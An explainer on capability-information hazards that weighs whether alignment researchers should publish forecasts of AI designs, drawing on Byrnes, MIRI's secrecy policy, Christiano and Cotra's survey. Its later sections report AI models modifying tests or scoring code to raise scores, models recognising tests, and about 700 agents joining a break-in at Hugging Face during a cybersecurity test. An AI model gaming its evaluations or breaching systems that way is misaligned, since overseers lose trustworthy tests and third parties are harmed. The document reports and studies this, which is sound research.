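# Capability-information hazards: when publishing forecasts of AI designs speeds up AI development

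## Why alignment researchers forecast AI designs, and how that can help AI developers

A capability-information hazard is true information that, once it spreads, helps people build more powerful artificial intelligence sooner. The subject comes up mainly in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Some alignment researchers try to predict how future AI systems will work so that safety methods will fit them. If such a prediction is right, AI developers can use it too.

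Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, get most of their ability from imitating human text. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), an alignment researcher who studies the brain, predicts that a different learning method, closer to that of the human cortex, will overtake them and lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can carry out large projects without human help. He wants safety researchers to prepare for that method now. Describing the method more exactly would help them prepare, but it would also help anyone who wants to build it. Byrnes publishes the outline but, as he wrote in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, declines to discuss some aspects of how he thinks developers will build AGI.

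### Why some safety work depends on the design

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) counts accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and sequential decision-making among the general capabilities, and describes alignment research as dealing with hazards such as dishonesty, power-seeking and dangerous goals. Both kinds of research have to start from some idea of a system's architecture, meaning its components, how they connect and how they learn.

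In *My research agenda and work* (2026), Seth Herd, who spent 23 years in a laboratory that modelled brain function with neural networks, describes two assumptions that alignment researchers usually make about future AI. He writes that those who experiment on current systems assume the AI that matters will resemble current AI. Those who work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning and decision-making, assume that nobody knows what it will look like, so they try to solve alignment for AI of any design. Herd instead tries to predict the first AI capable of taking control from humans, in enough detail to see where attempts to align it would fail. This kind of design forecast predicts which architecture or training method will lead to much more powerful AI, whereas a timeline forecast predicts only when AI will reach a given level of ability.

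Herd puts the chance that the first such system will be an extended LLM at 50 to 90 per cent. He expects developers to add lasting memory, the ability to notice errors and uncertainty, and a way of managing long plans. If a system keeps learning after release, its goals may drift after its developers have aligned it. The same design also allows a new safeguard, in which a separate copy of the model reviews each plan before the system acts on it. A researcher who studied only a chatbot without lasting memory or plans would have little reason to work on goal drift or plan review.

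Byrnes's forecast leads to other preparations. Developers commonly test what a model can do before they release it, but a brain-like system would learn continuously, so it might fail to understand something during the test and work it out later. Byrnes also estimates that at most two years will pass between the new method seeming irrelevant to AGI and its producing superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly everything. If that is right, researchers have to work out alignment and test procedures while the method is still obscure and good only for small demonstrations.

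Engineering experience gives some support for starting safety work early. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimates that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. The estimate is based on older technologies, and it supports early work of any kind, whichever forecast is correct. Some safety work, such as looking for bugs in source code, has to wait until the code exists.

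### Where a design forecast falls among information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard", defines it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He leaves open how such harms compare with the benefits of the same information, so calling information a hazard doesn't settle whether it should be kept secret.

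Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes demonstrating that something is possible is enough to make imitation more likely.

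Most design forecasts, if they are dangerous at all, are idea hazards. Herd, for example, describes how the brain learns new facts without overwriting old ones. A separate system stores experiences quickly, then replays the important ones to add them slowly to general knowledge. He says this is well known in cognitive neuroscience but does not seem to have carried over to AI. An AI company could try to build a counterpart from that description alone. Idea hazards and data hazards differ by degree, and adding working code and exact training settings would move the forecast towards a data hazard.

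Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects. Under this classification, a design forecast is a "development hazard", in which progress in a field of knowledge makes people more capable, with harmful consequences, whether or not they have a particular enemy in mind. He gives the example of the work in quantum and particle physics that laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. His separate category of "artificial intelligence hazard" covers the threat from an advanced program's own cognitive abilities.

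The requirement that the information be true is hard to apply to forecasts, because forecasters do not yet know whether their forecasts are correct. In the discussion of the forum post *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* (2023), one commenter suggested the term "conditional infohazard" for information that is hazardous only if it turns out to be correct. Most design forecasts fit this description when forecasters have to decide whether to publish them.

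### "Infohazard" and "exfohazard"

Forum writers shortened Bostrom's term to "infohazard", which now has two common meanings. It can mean knowledge that harms the person who has it, as a spoiler does to someone halfway through a novel, or knowledge that doesn't harm the person who has it but lets them harm others. The explainer *Can knowledge hurt you?* (2025) gives two other names for the second meaning: Anders Sandberg's "external information hazards" and "exfohazard", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, adopted.

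Yudkowsky had objected in July 2022 to calling collectively destructive information an "infohazard". Two weeks later, the AI company Conjecture published an "Internal Infohazard Policy", according to the list of posts on *Information Hazards*, a wiki page of the forum LessWrong. Later writers use both "infohazard" and the new word.

Design forecasts can be exfohazards. A correct forecast doesn't harm the engineer who reads it, and may earn them a good deal of money, but it harms people who wanted more time for safety work. Unlike a spoiler warning, which protects the listener, secrecy about AI designs withholds something the listener could use, so an author who asks for it needs to justify it by other people's interests. "Capability-information hazard" is narrower than "exfohazard" because it excludes information about pathogens, military plans and anything else that doesn't affect the speed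 of AI development.

### Capabilities externalities

Safety research can make AI more powerful even when it involves no forecasting. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general ability that comes as a side effect of work on a safety goal. They give the example of training a model on users' preferences, which can make the model smarter because users prefer smarter models. Their other example is truthfulness. A model becomes more truthful partly by being more accurate, which is a general capability, and partly by being honest and expressing the right degree of confidence. They advise safety researchers to concentrate on honesty and the expression of confidence.

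They also advise researchers to measure the side effect. For instance, someone who improves a model's ability to detect anomalies should check whether its accuracy on ordinary image recognition has also risen. Their own comparison of image models shows that anomaly detection can improve without a substantial gain in accuracy.

Someone forecasting an AI design can't run such a check, because there is no model to test. The forecast may still advance both alignment and capabilities. For example, Herd has worked on error-noticing in LLMs, and a model that catches its own mistakes would be more useful for alignment research and more capable in general. He hopes the alignment benefit will outpace the capability gain, but concedes that this will be tricky to aim for.

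A company can produce a capabilities externality in its own models without publishing anything, but a capability-information hazard arises only when information may reach other people who can build on it.

### How a forecast could speed up development

For a design forecast to speed up AI through its technical content, five things have to happen:

1. The forecast is right.
2. A capable team, with the skills and computing power to use it, notices it.
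3. The team tests it.
4. It works, meaning that the team sees a better system.
5. The team gets the idea earlier than it otherwise would have. The difference is the lead time.

If any step fails, there is no harm by this route. The probability that the first four steps all hold is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. Multiplying this by the expected lead time gives the expected speed-up. The steps are also connected. For example, a famous author makes a team more likely both to notice the idea and to spend money testing it.

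Forecasts often fail at the first step or are only partly right. Herd expects extended LLMs to be the first AI capable of taking control, while Byrnes expects LLMs never to reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. Herd reports that his 2023 forecast was largely wrong about speed and order. Early agents such as AutoGPT, which combined an LLM with a memory store and instructions for planning, did not quickly become useful. He was right that developers would concentrate on step-by-step reasoning.

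A correct idea may also go unnoticed. Byrnes writes that there are dozens of theories of what the layers of the human cortex do, and that they contradict one another. If one of them is correct, an AI company still has to pick it out.

Herd's earlier work on the brain shows how hard it is to judge these steps in advance. He had a theory of how a brain that works in parallel produces one thought after another. In his theory, the neurons that represent a thought become fatigued and others take over, and the pattern of the last thought determines which ones. He considered the theory too vague to publish, and later decided not to publish it to avoid speeding progress towards AGI. He now thinks publishing it would have made no difference, because LLMs have eclipsed brain-like approaches. This is one person's judgement in hindsight, and AI developers never had the chance to try the theory. His judgement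 also depends on LLMs keeping their lead, which Byrnes disputes.

The history of "chain of thought", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is relevant to the last two steps. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano (2023) writes that several people independently discovered the technique within two months of the release of OpenAI's model GPT-3. He says it didn't spread at first because few people had access to the model and the technique did not yet work very well. A sound idea can therefore fail its first test. OpenAI's staff had discussed the technique before they trained GPT-3, so an outsider who published it after the release would have given OpenAI no lead time, though other developers might have gained some.

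### The attention route

The five steps describe the idea route, in which a forecast gives developers technical help. A forecast can also speed up AI through the attention route, by persuading people that the field deserves more money and effort, even if it contains nothing an engineer could use. Christiano makes a similar distinction about information on what current models can do. People who had underestimated the models may invest more, and researchers who understand the models' limits may make more effective progress. He believes most of the acceleration comes through interest and investment. The proportions may differ for design forecasts, which usually have more technical content than the measurements of language models' abilities he was discussing.

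A forecast can speed up AI development by attracting attention, even if it is wrong or not new. An investor who believes a mistaken prediction may pay for computers and staff that advance AI in other ways. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes mistaken forecasts.

Precautions against one route may do nothing about the other. An author who announces that a new kind of AI is near but leaves out the mechanism gives engineers little to test, yet may still excite investors. Visible secrecy can increase that excitement. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because people who notice someone hiding an idea may conclude it is worth pursuing.

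Alignment researchers have taken three main positions on publication. Byrnes would withhold ideas that could substantially speed up AGI if correct, and let safety researchers work on them once someone else has published them. Christiano favours sharing information about what AI systems can and cannot do, because he expects better understanding to reduce the risk more than faster progress increases it. Others hold that most of the ideas researchers are afraid to publish are either wrong or already familiar to developers, and that secrecy mainly prevents researchers from getting useful criticism.

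## The case for keeping design forecasts private

Alignment researchers sometimes ask Byrnes how he thinks developers will build AGI, and on some points he refuses to answer. In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* he explains that his opinions on those points are all either wrong, and so unhelpful to the person asking, or hazardous, because a correct opinion might bring AGI substantially closer and leave less time for safety research. The researchers typically protest that they want the answer for alignment work, but Byrnes still declines, even supposing that it would help them.

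Byrnes uses "endgame safety" to mean the safety work that researchers do at the last moment, just before or even after people have AGI algorithms powerful enough to get out of control. He thinks that a researcher who can't start without knowing the design is attempting endgame work too early. That researcher could work on something else until a developer publishes the design, or prepare for each possibility. Preparing for every possibility is practical when there are only a few, but it would be much harder for the question of how the human cortex works, where Byrnes counts dozens of rival theories.

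Byrnes could also share a forecast with an alignment researcher in confidence, but he notes that he may not know the person well, or that the person may reasonably plan to publish. He also suspects that keeping secrets causes people a great deal of trouble.

Byrnes's 2025 forecast gives him an unusually strong reason for caution. He guesses that training a human-level AI from scratch with the new method would take something like one consumer gaming graphics card. Once the method had produced anything impressive, he thinks, developers would need at most about 30 person-years of research to build a superintelligence, and tens of thousands of groups could train one. An improvement to LLMs mostly helps the few companies that own very large data centres, which governments can at least find. If Byrnes is right about the computing power, governments could not contain a published recipe by watching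 data centres.

### The "Secret Knowledge X" argument

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that researchers would make more progress if they could talk freely, as they will in the endgame, when the important secrets are already out. Byrnes replied by supposing that he has some correct Secret Knowledge X, which would let another researcher work out Alignment Idea Y but is also a key ingredient for building AGI. The commenter would have him share X now so that work on Y can begin. Byrnes would rather wait, because somebody will publish X eventually, the researcher can work out Y then, and there is plenty of other useful alignment work to do in the meantime.

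Suppose, for illustration, that someone else would publish X in six years, and that AGI would arrive four years after X became public. If Byrnes publishes X today, AGI arrives in four years instead of ten. Researchers have four years to work on Y in either case, but publishing now loses them six years of other safety work. Byrnes compares hastening the endgame to having every alignment researcher hibernate for some number of years.

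The comparison changes if the main delay to AGI is some other missing piece that developers will take years to find. In that case, publishing X gives researchers more time for Y with little or no downside.

| What happens to X | Years until AGI | Years available for Y | Years available for all safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes withholds it | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| He publishes it, and nothing else holds AGI up | 4 | 4 | 4 |
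| He publishes it, and AGI comes forward by half the lead time | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| He publishes it, but another missing piece sets the date | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose publication makes X public L years sooner and brings AGI forward by a fraction f of that time. Researchers then gain (1 − f)L years for Y but lose fL years of safety work overall. Withholding X is better when f is close to one, or when Y is worth little more than the other work available.

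An author deciding whether to publish X can't easily estimate f. Byrnes rejects Kaj Sotala's argument for starting the endgame sooner partly because it depends on guessing which obstacles to AGI will come first, which he considers very difficult. The "Secret Knowledge X" argument depends on the same kind of guess.

Waiting to publish has an advantage if the forecast is wrong. Byrnes points out in another forum comment that someone who withholds a mistaken idea and works on something else has still chosen well, because they have not built a safety programme on the mistake or led others to do so.

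### Why the extra years matter

Byrnes expects researchers in the endgame to be desperately short of time, because if they hold AGI back for long, someone less careful will probably deploy it. This is a reason not to leave most of the work to them, even though he accepts that they will know more about how AGI works and will probably have early versions to test.

They could not make up the time by hiring. Ten times as many people rarely finish a job ten times as fast, and Byrnes thinks conceptual research is especially likely to need years of elapsed time. Nate Soares (2018), then executive director of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes that researchers cannot clear up some confusions about alignment until they have cleared up others, so extra staff cannot work on all of them at once.

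Persuading people takes years too. Byrnes cites evolution and plate tectonics, which scientists accepted gradually, partly as a new generation replaced the holdouts. An organisation that hires very fast also has to take people who know less or need long training. Researchers who have a misbehaving system to study still may not know how to repair it. They might train a deceptive AI to deceive more skilfully and believe they had fixed it, or discover too late to start again that the whole approach was wrong.

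Extra years may become less valuable if AI stops advancing. A commenter who agrees with Byrnes imagines that machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years. The commenter thinks alignment researchers would eventually have reached a point where they needed more capable systems to make progress, both to test their methods and to see what AGI might look like. The commenter believes the field is very far from that point.

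Another commenter on the post describes a situation in which delay would do harm. Suppose AI systems do much of the alignment research in the last years before AGI. With three leading developers, one of them focused on safety, about a third of automated research might go to safety. Two years later, with several more competitors, the share might be an eighth. These fractions are rough guesses, and the argument holds only if AI systems become both trustworthy and good at alignment research before anyone builds AGI.

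Byrnes argued in 2025 against relying on AIs to do alignment research. He expects LLMs to remain tools for human researchers, and he expects that by the time brain-like AIs can contribute to alignment research, inventing superintelligence will be much easier for them. Someone who thinks LLMs can do alignment research on their own has less reason to accept his claim that the work needs many calendar years.

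### MIRI's decision to keep results internal

Byrnes decides whether to publish each idea individually, but in 2018 MIRI adopted a general rule of keeping most of its results inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), described this as a break with the tradition of openness in computer science, where researchers routinely post their papers online.

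Much of MIRI's work was far from any product. Soares calls its aim "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI was also writing software to test its ideas. It hoped to find an alternative that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training. Soares did not expect the results to compete with ordinary machine learning at practical tasks soon.

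He worried that MIRI's discoveries might help developers later, and he used two examples from mathematics to explain why he couldn't tell whether they would. The first was interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations more reliable but not faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

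Probability theory is the other example. Nobody can sort photographs of cats with probability theory alone, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. If MIRI's discoveries played a similar role, publishing them might speed up AI development. Soares thought it was very hard to know what ideas might follow five or ten years after an insight, and concluded that MIRI should delay its releases, possibly for a very long time.

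Soares also expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's own research. Its researchers had been shying away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet thought through. At closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

Working privately would also save MIRI time on writing. Soares compared its early results to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. A small theoretical team might work privately for these reasons even if its results were harmless, so MIRI's choice is only partial evidence of how dangerous it thought its own results were.

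Soares expected keeping results private to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, get less criticism from outside, and lose chances to collaborate with people working on the same problems. The longer it held a result back, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone would waste effort rediscovering it.

Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the decision would be useful if only because it would generate data on the consequences, but it has generated little. A later MIRI strategy update quotes Soares as saying in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in that research to continue it as their main effort. In 2023 MIRI turned towards policy and public communication to seek an international agreement to halt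 progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

Secrecy was evidently not enough to make the research succeed. Because the work is unpublished, outsiders cannot judge whether critics would have found its problems sooner or whether developers would have benefited from its results.

### How much research to withhold

Soares has given more limited advice on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained neural network compute. Someone who understands why a network works may also see how to improve it. In 2023 he wrote that he still supported this research but that researchers should keep it closed insofar as it gave them understanding that could significantly advance the most capable systems.

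He guessed that the field was not close to such insights, and he thought that keeping its research private would hinder its growth. But he expected interpretability researchers to find serious capability improvements before they learned enough to make AI safe, so they would eventually have to keep their work private. He hoped that people at different organisations would form a network, promise not to use their understanding to advance capabilities, and share freely with one another. He thought it was much more important to stop the open publication of direct capabilities research.

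To follow this advice, researchers have to recognise the dangerous stage before they reach it. Soares leaves that judgement to them, although he had argued in 2018 that the consequences of an insight are very hard to predict. Interpretability researchers are better placed to judge this than MIRI's theorists were, because they can check whether a finding improves an existing model. But running that check would mean doing some capabilities research.

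In 2024 Tamsin Leake, another writer on alignment, went much further and argued that people should share almost all ideas and research about AI only in private, among trusted alignment researchers. She reasoned that more people, with more resources, are trying to build any superintelligence at all than an aligned one, and that a design for an aligned system is only a few changes away from an unaligned one. She therefore wants authors to ask whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and she believes the answer is almost always no.

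Leake thinks an idea can be unsafe to discuss even if it is already public. If it is 85 per cent of the way to being fully known, she would rather not take it to 87. She also thinks warning labels fail, because an author who calls an idea dangerous tells readers that it is powerful.

This rule would leave alignment researchers with far less to do in public than Byrnes's policy does. Byrnes lists a collection of 200 interpretability problems among the useful projects for people waiting for X, but interpretability is one of the subjects Leake wants people to stop posting about. She concedes that no system exists for sharing such work privately and advises people without one to keep their ideas to themselves.

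Leake accepts that this would make alignment harder. She still prefers it because she thinks alignment takes more sequential working time than capabilities, so anything that slows AI development is valuable. But secrecy could slow alignment researchers more than it slows developers. Engineers at a large AI company can keep sharing ideas with colleagues, while an independent alignment researcher who follows Leake's advice may have nobody to talk to.

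### If no important insights remain

Byrnes doesn't believe that current AI could lead to AGI without important new insights, but he finds it hard to be confident and wants some people to plan for that possibility. If no new insights are needed, there is no Secret Knowledge X to protect. Keeping a design forecast private would then gain no time for safety research, and would deprive other researchers of anything useful in it.

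Soares considered a similar possibility in 2018. If the neural networks of the day were already close to AGI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence capabilities, and most of their value would come from applying them directly to those networks. People at MIRI disagreed about how near AGI was, and Soares did not want to commit to a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Keeping results private avoided an irreversible step, since MIRI could still publish them later.

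An author who is unsure whether to publish has good reason to wait, provided there will be time to use the result afterwards. If AGI is two years away, an alignment idea kept private for two years will come out too late to help.

LLMs have since given Byrnes some reason to reconsider how many insights are missing. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the host Liron Shapira asked whether he was surprised that LLM agents could already do tasks lasting several hours. Byrnes replied that he had never had a strong view, but supposed he would be surprised by how powerful they were. He also gave up his earlier claim that LLMs would "plateau", because they may keep improving in many ways. He still expected that they would always be weaker than the human brain in some respects and that a new kind of AI would overtake them.

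### If one company keeps the idea to itself

Researchers who wait for someone to publish X may wait forever. Byrnes raises this possibility himself, imagining that the AI company DeepMind discovers X and hides it from its competitors. Someone on DeepMind's safety team could then work out Y. Byrnes would welcome this outcome, because DeepMind could go more slowly and spend longer on endgame safety while its competitors lacked X.

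This works only if the company's managers let the safety team see X and use their lead for safety work instead of products. Alignment researchers elsewhere could not work on Y or check the company's version of it. By 2025, Byrnes had also become less hopeful about this kind of delay. He wrote that year that a group with excellent secrecy and a long lead could make superintelligence arrive more gradually, but by months at best.

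The company might keep Y secret as well. In a May 2026 note, Daniel Tan suggests that AI companies probably have alignment science they can never publish, because it relates too closely to capabilities secrets such as post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour. He thinks this might explain why Anthropic gave so few details in a blog post on how it shapes the motivations of its model Claude. Tan is guessing, but if he is right, a second company that discovered X would have to work out Y for itself, and might not bother.

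### Byrnes's writing in 2025 and 2026

Byrnes's main concern is still AI that learns as the cortex does. In his December 2025 review, *My AGI safety research*, he says he has been working on this threat since 2019.

His own research is an example of work people can do before anyone builds such an AI. He studies reward functions, the part of a program that scores an AI's performance and so shapes the goals it learns. He expects developers of brain-like AI to start with obvious reward functions that will become catastrophically dangerous as the AI approaches human ability. If they notice the danger in time, he wants them to find many workable ideas already published.

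Byrnes compares his year of alignment research to wading through waist-deep mud, and he says both of his general plans for alignment have severe problems that may have no solution. This slow progress fits his claim that conceptual research takes years. It also suggests that other alignment researchers may overestimate how much his private opinions would help them, since he has had those opinions all along and has not solved the problem.

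*Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* (2025) lists projects that Byrnes offered to readers who wanted to help him. It originally included reverse-engineering the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps direct the eyes. He deleted the item in September 2026, with a note that the aspects he did not already understand were not helpful for AGI safety. The deletion is weak evidence that he has become more cautious about what he publishes, because he cited the item's lack of usefulness and did not mention any hazard.

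Meanwhile he has kept publicly describing what he thinks LLMs lack. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he argues that an LLM with fixed weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, cannot imitate what a system that keeps updating its weights does over millions of learning steps. One participant in the discussion sketched a possible way around the problem, but said they only wanted to go so far in brainstorming capabilities improvements.

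In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), Byrnes warns against AI that chooses its actions through reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and search (comparing possible plans). He thinks such algorithms, if they worked at all, would tend to produce AGIs willing to exterminate humanity.

Leake's reasoning implies that ambitious developers can learn where to look from a warning like this. But Byrnes says many researchers and companies are already trying to build AGI this way, so naming the class gives them little lead time. A correct account of how the cortex learns would give them far more, but Byrnes believes nobody has one yet.

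## The case for publishing what is known about AI capabilities

In July 2023, Paul Christiano, who then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. ARC Evals had requested it. This ARC team tested whether AI models could cause a catastrophe, and later became a separate organisation, METR. Christiano encouraged the team to publish more of what it learned, although he accepted that this might draw more money into AI. He was concerned with systems that developers had already built, whereas Byrnes wants to withhold ideas that developers do not have yet.

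Christiano was thinking mainly of language-model agents, which are LLMs inside programs that let them use tools and work through tasks in many steps. He wanted the team to share its test tasks, its results and its observations of what agents do well and badly. He would also share small improvements to an agent's design where these are hard to separate from the results. For example, a team testing whether a model can set up a server may have to write good instructions for the model, and anyone who reads the full test can reuse them.

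On 1 August 2023 Christiano added a note saying that the team had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but had left out transcripts and details of the agents. He thought the team should eventually share considerably more. His argument does not cover all information that makes AI stronger. One reader concluded from it that sharing test results and better prompts is fine, but sharing techniques for training the underlying models is bad.

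### How surprise adds to the risk

Christiano believed that over the next few years most of the risk would come from AI taking people by surprise. Developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions with it. For instance, how well a company should guard a model against theft depends on how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a cautious developer can wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust the results of a test that the model recognised.

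Governments also respond to what AI can do, and Christiano expects their response to depend heavily on information about capabilities unless an AI does something as alarming as taking over a data centre. He guesses that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk of catastrophe by "tens of percent". A 30 per cent cut, for example, would lower a 20 per cent risk to 14 per cent. He gives no calculation and says the effect is hard to quantify.

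An incident in 2026 supports Christiano's claim that developers misjudge their own systems. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company noticed only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI could not have published anything about the message board before then, because it had not noticed it. Outside researchers might have found it sooner, but only with access to OpenAI's training systems, which is much more than Christiano was asking for.

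### Who learns from published results

Christiano's "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the resulting acceleration. One reason is that the people advancing AI fastest work with language models every day and already have a good sense of what they can do, so published results mostly inform people outside the field.

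He also thinks extra enthusiasm has diminishing returns. Ambitious developers were already running short of computing power and trained scientists, so another excited investor would add less than the last one. He expects policy to be more sensitive to clear evidence. Because many things affect the pace of AI, including hardware, talent and commercial demand, he doubts that any one of them can have an enormous effect. He often finds that the causes people give when describing the dangers of acceleration add up to far more than 100 per cent of the variation in AI's pace.

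Investors are outsiders too, which is the argument's weak point. A report that alarms an official may also excite a fund manager, and Christiano's ratio depends on the official's response mattering more.

Test results can also encourage rivalry. One commenter worried that companies would compete for the best score on ARC's tests, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task without naming the model. Someone replied on the team's behalf that the team had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also makes models harder to compare.

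The ratio of 5 to 10 probably does not apply to design forecasts. Developers know more than the public about their current models, but they would not know about a learning method they had missed. An official could do little with a description of how the cortex learns, so developers may be the ones who learn the most from a correct and original design forecast.

### Overhang and the time trade

An overhang is a stock of unused easy gains that developers can take quickly once someone invests. In 2023, Christiano saw one forming in AI agents. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small investment later would produce a large jump in ability. Improving agents early would use up the easy gains and slow later progress.

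For example, he imagines that someone had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more and worse computers. He thinks the world would have been safer, because developers would already have been spending so much that they could not easily scale up further, and governments would have found further progress easier to regulate. But he expected acceleration in 2023 to be harmful on balance.

Christiano guesses that speeding up AI by one day through better agents slows later progress by half a day. He also guesses that a day of work on the risks when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, because more people will be doing that work and they will be able to study systems closer to the dangerous ones.

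Let *r* be the number of days regained and *v* the value of a later day, measured in present days. The net gain from losing one day now is *rv* − 1. His guesses of *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2 give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. Powerful AI arrives half a day sooner, but the better use of the later time exactly offsets this. The table also includes the ends of his range for *r*, 0 and 0.9, and two other values of *v*.

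| Days regained later | Net, if a later day is worth 1 day now | Net, if it is worth 2 | Net, if it is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If a day later is worth twice as much as a day now, speeding up progress by a day now is a net benefit only if it gives back more than half a day later. Whether it does depends on the overhang assumption, which is that other people would have made the same gains anyway once the money arrived. If early progress gives nothing back, the trade is a loss however valuable later time is. Christiano at one point calls the trade "probably" positive, which fits his remark that later time is in many cases worth much more than double.

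The number of days regained can also be negative. Speeding up every part of AI by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer, so the average across all kinds of progress has to be zero. Christiano thinks the number is above zero for neglected areas, because they have more room to expand later, and below zero for heavily funded ones. He puts software above zero and computer hardware well below.

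By that rule, some of the time lost by publishing a design forecast about a neglected architecture would be regained later. But Byrnes forecasts at most two years from obscurity to superintelligence, which leaves hardly any time to regain it.

Two commenters raised problems with the trade itself. One noted that people who build agents now also get better at building them, so they will make faster use of stronger models when they arrive. The other pointed out that Christiano has to assume the next big jump in ability won't be the catastrophic one, since days regained after a catastrophe are worth nothing.

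It is also easy to overstate by how many days a piece of information speeds up AI. Christiano counts days of overall AI progress, and a change to one part of development may shift the overall date very little. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the main stage in which a model learns from data) by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in his group's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The result concerns a delay at one company, but publishing an idea early may likewise bring powerful AI forward by less than the idea's lead time.

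### Agents and reward hacking

Another reason Christiano worried less about improvements to agents was that he thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. In the agents he described, a language model proposes one step at a time, in words people can read, and a person would probably approve of each step. Better agents would also let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models.

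He wrote that such agents might become as useful as humans before "any serious form of reward hacking" appeared. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the people who designed the scoring did not want. For example, a programming agent might rewrite a failing test so that it passes instead of fixing the bug.

A commenter on the post expected developers to build agents differently, by training them end to end with reinforcement learning in complicated environments. This means rewarding the system for completing the whole task and letting it learn how. The commenter thought this was among the worst ways to build AI that people can check and align. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked.

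The commenter's forecast has proved more accurate. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned to reason largely through rewards for correct final answers, and other developers trained their models in similar ways. In June 2025, METR reported that recent models, including OpenAI's o3, had tried to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face went much further. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Christiano expected simpler agents made of readable steps to be safe. The incident shows that developers moved away from his preferred design, but not that the design would have failed.

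He was right about one part of the design, since models still do much of their reasoning in readable text. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR researcher for Planned Obsolescence and published in July 2026, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told METR they did not use architectures that let models think in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read. This is the companies' own account, and several companies have also reported accidentally training on their models' written reasoning.

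The record weakens the case for sharing improvements to agents but has little effect on the case for sharing test results. Christiano said in the discussion that favouring openness about capabilities in general was reason enough by itself, and so was favouring better agents. The commenter who predicted end-to-end training also thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

### Ajeya Cotra's survey

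Christiano believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing such information. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, soon tested a similar claim. She wanted to pay researchers to measure what LLMs and agents could do, and she expected the work to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer. She worried about the "unilateralist's curse", the risk that when many people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic will go ahead even though most of the others think it harmful.

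*Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) describes the results of Cotra's survey about a funding call, or request for proposals (RFP). She wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, and 30 replied. She mainly asked whether the funding call would be positive or negative, ignoring what else she could do with the resources.

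| Answer | How the survey explained it | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | About as confident as the person ever gets on debated questions of AI strategy | 11 |
| Lean positive | Less confident than on other AI strategy debates | 14 |
| No idea | A probability of about 50 per cent, or one that swings widely around it | 4 |
| Lean negative | Less confident than on some other AI strategy debates | 1 |
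| Negative | About as confident as the person ever gets | 0 |

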